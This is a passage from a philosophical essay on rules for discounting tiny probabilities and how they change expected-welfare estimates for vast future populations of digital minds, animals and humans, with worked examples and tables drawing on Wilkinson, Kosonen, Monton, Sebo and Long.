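The argument depends on whether we may assign a probability of exactly zero to unlimited growth. Wilkinson grants that we might reasonably do this for the Pasadena game, perhaps because we know that nobody will ever play it. He thinks it would be far more overconfident to rule out humanity's survival into the distant future. He is right, but survival is a much weaker condition than multiplying without any limit on total value. The physical estimates of the reachable universe all give finite totals, though speculative physics, such as creating new universes, might remove the limit.

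### Wilkinson's repair

One response is to use a utility function that flattens out at both extremes. Wilkinson suggests the square root as an example, but it turns tails with a = 0.5 into tails with a = 1, which still leaves the expectation undefined. A cube root would be flat enough to make the expectation defined.

Wilkinson would rather keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory. His proposal, Invariant Value Theory, orders the outcomes from worst to best, cuts off an equal probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the middle. Unlike a discounting rule, which keeps its cut at a fixed size, it then shrinks the cuts towards zero. If the result converges to a finite number, that number is the value of the prospect. The Aquila game gets a value of zero because its good and bad sides cancel at every stage.

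An extended version compares two actions by matching their outcomes, worst with worst, median with median and best with best, and subtracting one from the other at each point in the line before shrinking the cuts. It gives the right answers where earlier proposals fail. Saving a child improves every outcome by the same amount, so it ranks above doing nothing. Making extinction less likely is also an improvement if the future leans towards good lives.

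A drawback of the theory is that it violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when you mix both with the same chance of some third option. Wilkinson replies that any theory able to handle such cases must give up either Independence or some other very plausible condition. Cutting equal amounts from both ends may also look arbitrary. He defends it as the only method of this kind that always values a symmetric prospect at its midpoint, which seems fair to anyone who already favoured expected value.

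The repaired theory gives the far future even more weight than the basic sum does. If the distribution leans towards good futures, any increase in their probability is better than any certain finite benefit, even one as large as the whole biological term of 10¹⁴ or a trillion times larger. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this result.

A firm limit on population size would make the expected value finite again, but the value would then depend largely on the limit. With a = 0.5, raising the limit from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁶⁰ lives multiplies the expected number of lives by ten. A disagreement about how distant galaxies might be engineered could therefore change the estimate more than everything known about life on Earth.

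## Rules that ignore small probabilities, applied to the sum

Discounting rules are meant to stop remote possibilities like these from determining the answer. In the worked example, the result depends mainly on whether the threshold, t, is above or below one in a trillion. When the uncertainty covers many possible population sizes, the exact wording of the rule also matters, because two versions with the same threshold can give expected numbers of digital minds that differ by a factor of more than 10^30.

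### Four versions of the rule

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, no matter how much is at stake. Kosonen sets out several ways to make this precise.

Naive Discounting ignores every outcome whose probability is below t, then takes the expected value of the rest. The surviving probabilities add up to less than one, so the rule rescales them by dividing each by their sum. If K is that sum and v(o) is the value of an outcome, the value of the prospect is

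V = Σ [p(o) / K] × v(o), counting only outcomes with p(o) ≥ t

Suppose a ticket has a 50% chance of paying $10, a 1% chance of paying $100 and a 49% chance of paying nothing. Its ordinary expected value is $6. With a threshold of 3%, the rule drops the $100 prize, which leaves 99% of the probability. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 raises the chance of $10 to 0.50 / 0.99, so the ticket is worth about $5.05. In the worked example, rescaling makes no visible difference because dropping a one-in-a-trillion outcome leaves the remaining probability, K, almost exactly 1.

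Lexical Discounting ranks prospects by their value under Naive Discounting and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. Someone who follows this rule still prefers good digital lives to bad ones if the options do equally well on everything more probable. But a sure gain of one human life outweighs any improvement for the 10³⁰ minds.

State Discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. Several states can lead to the same outcome, so the rule must specify which states count as one. Kosonen merges states if each option under comparison has the same payoff in all of them. Suppose one option would lead to 10³⁰ digital minds in either of two states, each with a probability of 0.00006, and the threshold is 0.0001. If the alternative never leads to digital minds, the two states merge into one with a probability of 0.00012, which is above the threshold, so the rule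 doesn't ignore it. If the alternative leads to digital minds in only one of the two states, the states stay separate and the rule ignores both.

Kosonen distinguishes versions that compare options two at a time, all at once, or each against a baseline of doing nothing, and shows that every version breaks some plausible principle of rational choice. If the baseline is a world without digital minds, State Discounting gives the same total as Naive Discounting in the worked example. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that agents who exclude a state won't take any bet on it. Someone who excluded the digital population would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth a fortune if that population appeared.

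Tail Discounting orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end, divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, and takes the expected value. If an outcome falls only partly within a removed tail, the rule removes only that part of its probability. For example, suppose t is 3% and a ticket pays nothing with a probability of 49%, $10 with 49% and $100 with 2%. The cut at the top removes the whole chance of $100 and one percentage point of the chance of $10. The cut at the bottom removes three percentage points of the chance of nothing. The value is (0.48 × $10) / 0.94, or about $5.11. Kosonen and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) both use the removed tails to break ties.

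### Proposed thresholds

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours, which reasonable people usually ignore. That daily risk is about 3.6% a year. A man of 56 in a rich country now faces a much lower risk, so the same reasoning would give a lower threshold today.

Buffon's contemporary Condorcet set his threshold at 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in one day and a 37-year-old man's. Presumably few 47-year-old men are more cautious from day to day because of this difference.

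Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), because Monton treats the chance of a fair coin landing tails about fifty times in a row as negligible. Monton doesn't claim that this threshold is objectively correct and thinks each person may choose their own. Kosonen finds that reasonable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better. The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to, and that the threshold may vary between situations.

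With p at one in a trillion, Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds both remove the digital term and leave an expected total of 10¹⁴. Monton's threshold is 2,000 times lower than p, so the digital term stays and the total is about 10¹⁸. All three thresholds are attempts to say which chances a sensible person ignores, but the highest is 200 billion times the lowest.

Uncertainty about p may matter more than the choice between Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. If someone accepts the 73% chance that digital minds will be created and gives even odds that they have welfare, p reaches Buffon's threshold once the chance of astronomical spread is at least about 1 in 3,650. They could then adopt any of the three thresholds and keep the digital term.

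### When the rule reverses the result

The worked example has two possible outcomes, so the general condition is easy to derive. Without discounting, the digital term is the larger one if p is above the break-even probability, p* = Mb/(Nd). Under Naive Discounting the total becomes

- Mb + pNd, if p ≥ t
- Mb, if p < t

If p is at or above t, nothing changes. If p is below both t and p*, the rule removes the digital term, but the biological term was already larger. So Naive Discounting reverses which term is larger only if

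p* < p < t

This requires t > p*, or equivalently N > Mb/(td). If digital lives are as good as human ones, then with Buffon's threshold and the biological term of 10¹⁴, reversal is possible for any digital population above 10¹⁸ minds.

Discounting shrinks the expected total by a factor of 1 + p/p*, because the total before discounting is (1 + p/p*) times the biological term. This factor is 10,001 in the worked example and would be about a trillion if p were just under Buffon's threshold. Monton's threshold, t, is only five times p*, so discounting under it can shrink the total at most sixfold. It reverses the result only if p is in the narrow range between 1 in 10 quadrillion (p*) and 1 in 2 quadrillion (t).

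The range widens as N grows, because p* falls while t stays fixed. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives in place of 10³⁰, p* is 10⁻⁴⁴, and Monton's threshold reverses the result across a range of more than 28 powers of ten. The next table applies the condition to the digital populations considered earlier, using the absolute value of the estimated welfare of all organisms now on Earth.

| Digital population | p* | Reversal with Buffon's threshold | Reversal with Monton's threshold |
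|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 | never | never |
| Solar System | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | p from 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ | never |
| Milky Way | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | p from 7 × 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁴ | p from 7 × 10⁻²¹ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Affectable universe | 7 × 10⁻³¹ | p from 7 × 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁴ | p from 7 × 10⁻³¹ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

So Monton's rule never changes which side has more expected welfare when the digital population fills the Solar System. It matters only if the digital population is spread across many stars or the biological side is much smaller than estimated.

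### Just above the threshold

Naive Discounting makes the total jump at the threshold. In the worked example with Buffon's threshold, the total is 10¹⁴ for any p below 1 in 10,000. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the sum includes the whole digital term, and the total is 10²⁶.

Tail Discounting has no jump. If p is at most t, the cut at the top removes the digital outcome completely. If p is above t, the cut removes t of its probability and leaves p − t, so the digital term becomes

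Nd × (p − t) / (1 − 2t)

which is very nearly (p − t)Nd when t is small. Suppose that p is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and t is Monton's 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Naive Discounting keeps the full digital term of 6 × 10¹⁴, six times the biological one. Tail Discounting keeps only 10⁻¹⁶ of the probability, so the digital term is 10¹⁴ and the two sides are equal. When p is far above t the difference hardly matters. At one in a trillion, Tail Discounting with Monton's threshold keeps 99.95% of the digital term.

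The reversal condition changes too. Under Tail Discounting, the digital term is the larger one only if (p − t)/(1 − 2t) is above p*, so the rule reverses the result when

p* < p < p* + t(1 − 2p*)

The upper limit is roughly p* + t. Tail Discounting can therefore reverse the result even when t is below p*, which Naive Discounting cannot do. If p* is 0.001, t is 0.0001 and p is 0.00105, the digital term is 5% larger than the biological term before discounting and 5% smaller after.

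For an astronomical population, though, the smooth start does little to stop the digital term from dominating. With Buffon's threshold in the worked example, the digital term overtakes the biological one again once p exceeds 1 in 10,000 by just 10⁻¹⁶, which is a trillionth of the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point with a threshold of 0.00001. Tail Discounting still ranks any sure payoff below a 0.000011 chance of some large enough payoff, and favoring that gamble seems hardly less objectionable than favoring one with a 0.00001 chance.

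*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends discounting, favours a weight that shrinks smoothly to zero as the probability falls to the threshold. This removes the jump but doesn't help much with very large N. Even if a probability just above Buffon's threshold got only a thousandth of its usual weight, 10³⁰ digital minds would still contribute 10²³ to the sum.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes another way to treat the tails, rounding extreme outcomes to the value at the cut instead of removing them. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a rule of this kind that applies half the threshold at each end. With only two outcomes, rounding brings back the jump. Once the chance of digital minds exceeds the probability cut from the top, the outcome at the cut is the digital population, so rounding doesn't change it and the full digital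 term stays in the sum.

### The Outcome Individuation Problem

The result of Naive Discounting depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an astronomical digital population, and that its size is then equally likely to be any whole number from 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³⁰. That chance is ten times Buffon's threshold, so the digital minds would count if all the possible sizes were treated as one outcome. But if each of the roughly 10³⁰ sizes is a separate outcome, each has a probability of about 10⁻³³, which is below every threshold above. Naive Discounting then ignores them all, leaving a total of 10¹⁴.

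If we describe all these sizes as one outcome, "at least 10³⁰ digital minds", the rule keeps it and the digital term is about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The two descriptions fit the same facts, but the totals differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem.

In other cases the rule discards every possible outcome. Pruss imagines a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. The lottery is plainly worth playing, but every payoff has a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider a prize of happy life that could last any fraction of a year, chosen from the real numbers between 0 and 1. Each exact length has a probability of zero. The biological side of the sum has the same problem, because nobody can assign a probability of even 1 in 10,000 to any exact number of soil mites.

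Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other. This lets us ignore differences that don't matter, such as the colour of the computers, but under totalism each additional happy mind makes an outcome slightly better. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* similarly notes that every second that passes could add a little value to the world.

Another suggestion is to lower the threshold until at least one outcome exceeds it. That wouldn't help here if we treat the biological total as known, because "no digital minds" has a probability of 99.9% and already exceeds the threshold, so the threshold would not be lowered. Tarsney mentions a rule that ignores outcomes much less probable than the most probable one, and it fails for the same reason.

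*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping outcomes before applying the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a prospect offers two prizes, ten million units and one unit, each with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million. Either prize alone is too improbable to count. Together they have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and an average value of about five million units, so the group passes the threshold and the large prize affects the result. The post calls this suspicious and allows grouping only for payoffs of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. That rule would allow grouping prizes of ten million and nine million units, but not the two prizes in the example.

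This solves the example with 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³⁰ minds, since all the sizes are within a factor of two. According to the post, the fix fails for a prospect with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before, because every group again falls below the threshold. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

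Tail Discounting avoids the problem because it uses the probability that things turn out at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome, rather than the probability of that outcome alone. If we divide an outcome into a million slightly different ones, they all keep practically the same rank and the same total probability. In the example, the outcomes with digital minds rank highest and have a total probability of 1 in 1,000. Cutting the top 1 in 10,000 of probability removes the largest tenth of the possible sizes, and the remaining nine tenths average 1.45 × 10³⁰ minds. The digital term falls from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁷, however finely we divide the sizes.

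### A spread-out population

The sizes in that example were all close together. A more realistic forecast might cover everything from a handful of minds to a population spread across galaxies. Suppose that the chance of more than n digital minds is

P(N > n) = n^(−1/10)

for sizes up to 10⁵⁰, with the remaining probability at exactly 10⁵⁰. This gives a 50% chance of more than 1,000 minds, a 6% chance of more than a trillion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of more than 10³⁰. The remaining probability at 10⁵⁰ is 1 in 100,000. In the notation used earlier for the steepness of the fall, a = 0.1, so a population that has reached any given size has a 79% chance of going on to reach ten times that size. This is a very optimistic forecast about numbers, and it gives 10³⁰ minds a billion times the probability in the worked example.

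To find the expected number of minds, add up P(N > n) over all sizes. With an upper limit of 10⁵⁰, the result is

(10⁵⁰)^0.9 / 0.9 = 1.1 × 10⁴⁵

Now apply Tail Discounting with Buffon's threshold. The chance of more than n minds is 1 in 10,000 when n is 10⁴⁰, so the rule removes everything above that size. The sizes below it contribute

(0.1 / 0.9) × (10⁴⁰)^0.9 = 1.1 × 10³⁵

The cut at the bottom removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of almost no digital minds, which makes no visible difference. If each digital life is worth one human life, the digital term has fallen by a factor of ten billion, to about 10³⁵, which is still 10²¹ times the biological term of 10¹⁴. Rounding the largest populations down to 10⁴⁰, instead of removing them, leaves a digital term ten times as large, about 10³⁶.

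Condorcet's threshold gives a different result because it is lower than the chance of exactly 10⁵⁰ minds. Applying it removes about 69% of that chance, so the expected number falls only to 4 × 10⁴⁴. Monton's threshold leaves the expected number practically unchanged.

Naive Discounting with Buffon's threshold gives a completely different answer: the expected number of digital minds is about 70. Each exact size above about 530 has a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the rule ignores it, even though these sizes together have a probability of 53%. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 more than doubles them.

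Grouping population sizes before applying the rule gives results in between, but they depend on how the sizes are grouped. If each group covers a factor of ten, starting from 1, the rule keeps populations up to 10³⁴, and the expected number of minds is about 4 × 10²⁹. If each covers a factor of 100, the rule keeps populations up to 10³⁶, and the expected number is about 3 × 10³¹. Tarsney also describes a version that removes the least probable outcomes until their combined probability reaches t. Here that version would keep the largest population, 10⁵⁰ minds, because that exact size is far more probable than any particular size near it.

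How much Tail Discounting removes depends on how steep the distribution is. The next table changes only *a*, keeping the upper limit of 10⁵⁰ and Buffon's threshold.

| a | Chance of reaching ten times the size | Expected minds before the cut | Largest size kept | Expected minds after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.3 × 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
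| 0.25 | 56% | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 32% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |

The digital term is larger than 10¹⁴ in every row before the cut, but only in the first two rows afterwards. The cut removes most of the expected value in all four rows, but it changes the ranking only where the remaining outcomes contribute less than the biological term. With Buffon's threshold, that happens when a is above about 0.22, that is, when the chance of reaching each further tenfold increase in size is below about 61%.

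For the forecast with a = 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 2% before biological minds had more expected welfare than digital minds. Few people would ignore a 2% chance of something important. So someone who thinks the possible sizes are this spread out can use Tail Discounting with any of the historical thresholds and still conclude that digital minds have most of the expected welfare. They would have to defend the figure of 79% per step, which is a claim about growth and survival over fifty successive tenfold steps. The worked example corresponds to about 40% per step, and at that rate applying Buffon's threshold leaves fewer than a million expected minds.

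### Good and bad tails together

Digital lives might also be bad. Let g be the chance of 10³⁰ minds with good lives (d = 1) and q the chance of 10³⁰ minds with bad lives (d = −1). The ordinary digital term is (g − q) × 10³⁰. Tail Discounting then has three possible results:

- If g and q are both below t, the rule removes both outcomes and leaves the biological term.
- If both are above t, it takes t from each, so the cuts cancel and the digital term stays almost exactly the same.
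- If only one is above t, the other disappears and the larger chance loses t.

In the earlier example, p was one in a trillion and the split between good and bad lives was 51% to 49%, which gave a digital term of 2 × 10¹⁶. Monton's threshold doesn't change that figure, because the chances of good and bad lives are each about 1,000 times the threshold. Buffon's threshold is higher than both chances, so it removes both outcomes.

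The most troubling results come when a rule removes one outcome entirely but not the other. Suppose there is a 0.0003 chance of 10³⁰ good lives and a 0.00009 chance of 10³³ terrible ones. The ordinary digital term is about −9 × 10²⁸. With Buffon's threshold, Tail Discounting removes the whole bad outcome and a third of the chance of the good one, so the digital term becomes +2 × 10²⁶. The term would be the same if the bad outcome involved 10⁶⁰ terrible lives. If the chance of the bad outcome rose from 0.00009 to 0.00011, Tail Discounting would count part of that chance, and the digital term would drop to about −10²⁸.

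Kosonen gives a similar case with money, in which a small chance of losing a million dollars, or any larger amount, counts for nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find the consequences of a threshold even less plausible for very bad outcomes than for very good ones. That seems right. Refusing to pursue a remote chance of paradise may be sensible caution, but under the same rule we would also disregard a remote chance of suffering on any scale.

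Tail Discounting still counts an improbable disaster if there is a large enough chance of both better and worse outcomes. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* argues that the rule therefore probably wouldn't ignore human extinction, even if it were very unlikely, since there may be a large enough chance of both. Similarly, the rule ignores a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ terrible digital lives if that is the worst thing that could happen. But if there is also a 1% chance of 10⁴⁰ terrible lives, the smaller disaster is no longer in the tail, and the rule counts it at practically its full probability.

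When a forecast spreads probability over many population sizes, ignoring small probabilities can also change the ratio of good to bad. If the forecast with a = 0.1 gives a 60% chance of good lives and a 40% chance of bad lives at every population size, the good side contributes 6.7 × 10⁴⁴ before discounting and the bad side 4.4 × 10⁴⁴, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Cutting 1 in 10,000 from each end removes good populations above about 6 × 10³⁷ but bad ones above about 10³⁶, because bad populations are less probable and so their chance of exceeding a given size falls to 1 in 10,000 at a smaller size. The good side then contributes 6.7 × 10³² and the bad side 1.2 × 10³¹, a ratio of 58 to 1.

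The new ratio is the old one raised to the tenth power. Even a 51% to 49% split, which starts at 1.04 to 1, becomes about 1.5 to 1. Equal cuts to tails this heavy therefore favor the more probable side. The digital term is still positive and far larger than 10¹⁴, but bad lives, which had 40% of the probability, now offset less than 2% of the good.

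## A small chance of what: one mind, one route or one act

In the worked example, one in a trillion is the chance that a whole population of 10³⁰ digital minds comes to exist. Someone who ignores probabilities below some threshold might apply it to a narrower event, such as one system being sentient, one project creating a vast population, or one donation changing the outcome. The same threshold can then lead to different conclusions from the same facts, depending on the event chosen.

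### One mind

Suppose that 10³⁰ computers will certainly exist, that each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient, and that each sentient one would have as much welfare as a human life. The expected digital welfare is 10¹⁸ human-life-equivalents, as before. The effect of a threshold on this figure depends on whether the chances are independent.

If each computer's chance of being sentient is independent of the others', the number of sentient minds will almost certainly be very close to 10¹⁸, typically differing from it by about a billion, or a billionth of the total. Someone who ignores each computer's chance because it is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would count no digital welfare, even though about 10¹⁸ sentient minds almost certainly exist.

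If one fact settles the matter for every computer, such as whether silicon chips can support experience, the same figures give a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ sentient minds and a near-certainty of none. Ignoring the small chance in this case means disregarding a very unlikely outcome.

Ordinary risks show the same difference. If a factory's fumes give each of ten million neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, about ten of them will die. A dam with a one-in-a-million chance of bursting and drowning all ten million also kills ten people in expectation, but it will almost certainly kill nobody. Nobody should ignore the risk from the factory, while it is at least debatable whether to ignore the risk from the dam.

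Tail Discounting treats the two cases differently without an extra rule, because it depends only on total welfare. With independent chances and Buffon's threshold, it excludes totals more than about four billion away from 10¹⁸ and leaves the digital term almost unchanged. If a single fact determines whether all the computers are sentient or none are, Tail Discounting removes the digital term. Naive Discounting runs into the Outcome Individuation Problem when the chances are independent, because even the most likely exact number of sentient computers has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

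Kosonen uses a case she calls Celebratory Gunfire to show what goes wrong when one applies a threshold person by person. Someone fires into the air during a celebration, and everyone nearby feels a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's chance of being hit is tiny. Say there are 20,000 people and an 80% chance that the bullet hits one of them. Each person's risk is then 1 in 25,000, below Buffon's threshold. If we ignore that risk, the shot counts as better for everyone, even though it has an 80% chance of badly injuring someone.

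She concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must give up Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person. If they kept it, they would permit severe harms in exchange for trivial benefits. She accepts this drawback of discounting, though she allows that parents choosing for their own child may consider only that child's prospects.

The reasoning behind the gunshot is common in everyday life. Dougherty notes in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that we sometimes take a minuscule risk of someone's death to give that same person a small benefit. If we do this for enough people, somebody will die. Similarly, a company might run a trillion sentient programs, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of lasting agony. Each program's risk would be far below Buffon's threshold, but about a million programs would suffer.

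### Whether the doubts are shared

Most doubts about digital sentience concern facts that many computers share. If experience requires living tissue, no ordinary computer has experiences, however many computers there are. Copies of one program also share a design, so a flaw that rules out experience in one copy rules it out in all of them. Each computer's chance of being sentient would be fully independent of the others' only if something gave experience to one computer in a trillion more or less at random, and none of the leading theories of consciousness works that way.

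Some doubts do vary from system to system, though. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long discuss a dozen proposed conditions for consciousness, including a body, self-awareness and a global workspace, which is a mechanism that broadcasts information throughout a system. The answer to whether consciousness requires a global workspace is the same for all computers, but whether a particular computer has one depends on its design. In a population with very many designs, a one-in-a-hundred chance that any given system has a workspace means that about a hundredth of the population has one.

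Let s be the chance that the shared conditions hold, and r the fraction of minds that are sentient if they do. Then there is a chance s that about rN minds are sentient. In all four rows below, each mind has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient, and the expected number of sentient minds is 10¹⁸.

| Shared chance, s | Fraction sentient if it holds, r | Resulting prospect | Historical thresholds that remove it |
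|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ minds | Buffon, Condorcet |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | one-in-a-million chance of 10²⁴ minds | Buffon, Condorcet |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% chance of 10²⁰ minds | none |
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | near-certainty of 10¹⁸ minds | none |

Someone who thinks that computers can probably be conscious, but that almost none will have the right design, is near the bottom of the table and shouldn't use a threshold to dismiss digital minds. Someone who doubts that computers can be conscious at all is near the top. The worked example is in the top row for a different reason, which is that an event such as the collapse of civilisation could prevent all 10³⁰ minds from ever existing.

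Doubts about animal sentience have a similar structure. Rethink Priorities treats the sentience of a species as a single fact about all its members. In one of its invented examples, a project raises the welfare of each of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0, and shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. The expected gain is 100,000 units, compared with a certain gain of 40,000 from spending the money on 1,000 people. Shrimp of one species have much the same nervous system, so there is a 90% chance that the project does no good. If each shrimp instead had an independent 10% chance, about ten million would be sentient and the project would almost certainly gain about 100,000 units.

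It is less clear how strongly the chances of sentience in different species are correlated. Rethink Priorities imagines a donor who divides money between shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, giving each a 10% chance of sentience. The donor adds these up and expects a 50% chance of helping at least one sentient group. That is right only if no two groups can both be sentient. If their chances are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and if either all are sentient or none are, it is 10%. Independence is more plausible if sentience evolved separately in several lineages. Four of the five are insects with broadly similar brains, so the true figure is probably much nearer 10% than 41%.

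Sebo asked whether a threshold should apply to each microbe or to microbes as a group. To the extent that the same fact determines whether each microbe is sentient, the choice doesn't matter, because the chance that a given microbe is sentient is then the same as the chance that any are.

### A threshold for moral consideration

Sebo and Long argue that we should give at least some moral consideration to any individual being with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this threshold by 2030. They would set the threshold lower themselves but chose 1 in 1,000 to be generous to sceptics.

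They distinguish a being's chance of mattering from the chance that an act harms it. Suppose a being has a 1-in-40 chance of having moral standing and, if it does, an act has a 1-in-40 chance of harming it. The chance of a harm that matters is then 1 in 1,600, so under their threshold we might be allowed to ignore that risk, but we have to consider the being to find that out.

An act that affects many copies of the same system can exceed the threshold even when the risk to each copy is below it. Suppose an act affects a million copies, and there is a 1-in-40 chance that they all matter and otherwise none do. If each copy separately has a 1-in-40 chance of being harmed, the chance that any given copy both matters and is harmed is 1 in 1,600. But the act has a 1-in-40 chance of harming about 25,000 beings who matter, which is 25 times the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

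Whether doubts are independent also affects the estimate for a single system. Sebo and Long multiply together the chances that each proposed condition is either unnecessary or met, and show that even very sceptical inputs can leave about a 1-in-1,000 chance of AI consciousness by 2030. Ten independent doubts, each with a 50% chance of being fatal, leave a chance of 1 in 1,024, but if either all ten are fatal or none is, the chance is 50%. Sebo and Long grant that their conditions probably aren't independent, and expect that meeting one will make others easier to meet at least as often as it makes them harder. A sceptic who treats overlapping doubts as independent can therefore push the estimate below almost any threshold by adding more doubts.

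### One route

A vast digital population could come about by many routes. Suppose there are a million routes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and no two can both happen. One route might be that a particular company creates the first of these minds in a particular decade on a particular kind of chip. The probability of each route is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but the total probability is 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. Someone who dismissed each route separately would have dismissed an expected 10²⁷ minds.

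Kosonen gives a similar warning about existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of one within a hundred years at 1 in 6. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the average chance per hour is roughly 1 in 5 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Kosonen argues that no acceptable way of dividing up outcomes should lead us to ignore a risk of 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends pooling similar outcomes before applying the threshold, which avoids this mistake.

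A requirement shared by every route limits their combined probability. If every route requires that computers can be conscious, for example, the total can't exceed the chance that they can be. So if one in a trillion is somebody's guess for one detailed route, p should be higher, perhaps much higher, because other routes lead to the same result. But if it is their guess for the chance of meeting a requirement that all the routes share, considering more routes can't raise p above one in a trillion.

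### One act

A donor needs to know how much a donation would change the expected total. In the worked example, an act that increased p by one part in a billion would add 10⁹ expected lives.

Kosonen works through the case of a donor with $10,000. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for a little over $4,000, so the donation could save about 2.5 lives that way. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction (or, with AI, of something as bad) over the next hundred years. She estimates three such reductions:

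- **AI safety.** The risk from AI is at least 0.1%, and $1 billion of work would cut it by 1%. The donor pays for a hundred-thousandth of that work, so the reduction is 0.001 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.
- **Pandemics.** The risk is about 1 in 22,000, and $250 billion spent on health systems would cut it by 1%. The donor's share comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- **Asteroids.** The risk from large undiscovered asteroids is about 1 in 15 billion. Finding them all would cost up to $1.2 billion and cut the risk by 5%, so the donor's share is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

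Dividing 2.5 lives by each reduction gives the number of future people needed for the donation to do as much good as bednets. The lifespans are based on an assumed 11 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years.

| Cause | Risk reduction from $10,000 | Future people needed | How long humanity must last | Thresholds it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years | Monton's |
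| Pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years | Monton's |
| Asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years | none |

(The 265 years for AI include the next century, whose people she doesn't count as part of the far future.)

These inputs date from 2022 or earlier. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) repeats the argument, and *Summary*, a forum post about that paper, gives the same figures. The AI inputs are probably the most outdated. They draw on a survey in which experts gave even odds that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2061, which now looks slow. The 0.1% risk was also deliberately low, as the same experts' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. With a 5% risk, the donor's reduction would be 1 in 200 million, which would require only 500 million future people but would still be far below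 Condorcet's threshold. The least certain input is the 1% cut for $1 billion, which is a judgment about research nobody has done yet.

### Whether the future is large enough without digital minds

Some people argue that the far future matters so much only because it might contain digital minds or settlements in space. If we follow a rule that excludes those possibilities as too improbable, there may be too few future people left to justify spending on the far future. Kosonen calls this the Small Future Argument.

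She answers that people on Earth may be enough. Judging by natural causes of extinction alone, humanity should last at least another 87,000 years, which means about 12 trillion more people. That is nearly 500 times as many as AI safety needs to beat bednets, but too few for pandemic prevention or asteroid detection. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as the average related species, there will be 140 trillion people, and pandemic prevention will also beat bednets. Asteroid detection will do so only if humanity lasts for most of the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable.

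The case for AI safety doesn't depend on a very long future. An expected lifespan of 265 years corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.38% a year, while Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is only 0.18% a year. Even at 0.38%, nearly all of the expected 265 years fall within the first 2,000 years, and the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. She adds that it would be overconfident to treat digital minds or space settlement as nearly impossible, and that including them makes the future far larger.

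Her answer succeeds as a reply to someone who counts only humans. But human survival also affects how many animals live and how well they live, and by the earlier estimates animals account for nearly all of the biological term. If their lives are mostly bad, it matters a great deal whether humanity increases or reduces their numbers. The comparison with bednets leaves out these effects on animals.

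Thorstad raises a different problem, which is that continuing risk shrinks the expected future. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Survival is worth v/r, made up of v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, so the gain is

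fr × v/r = fv

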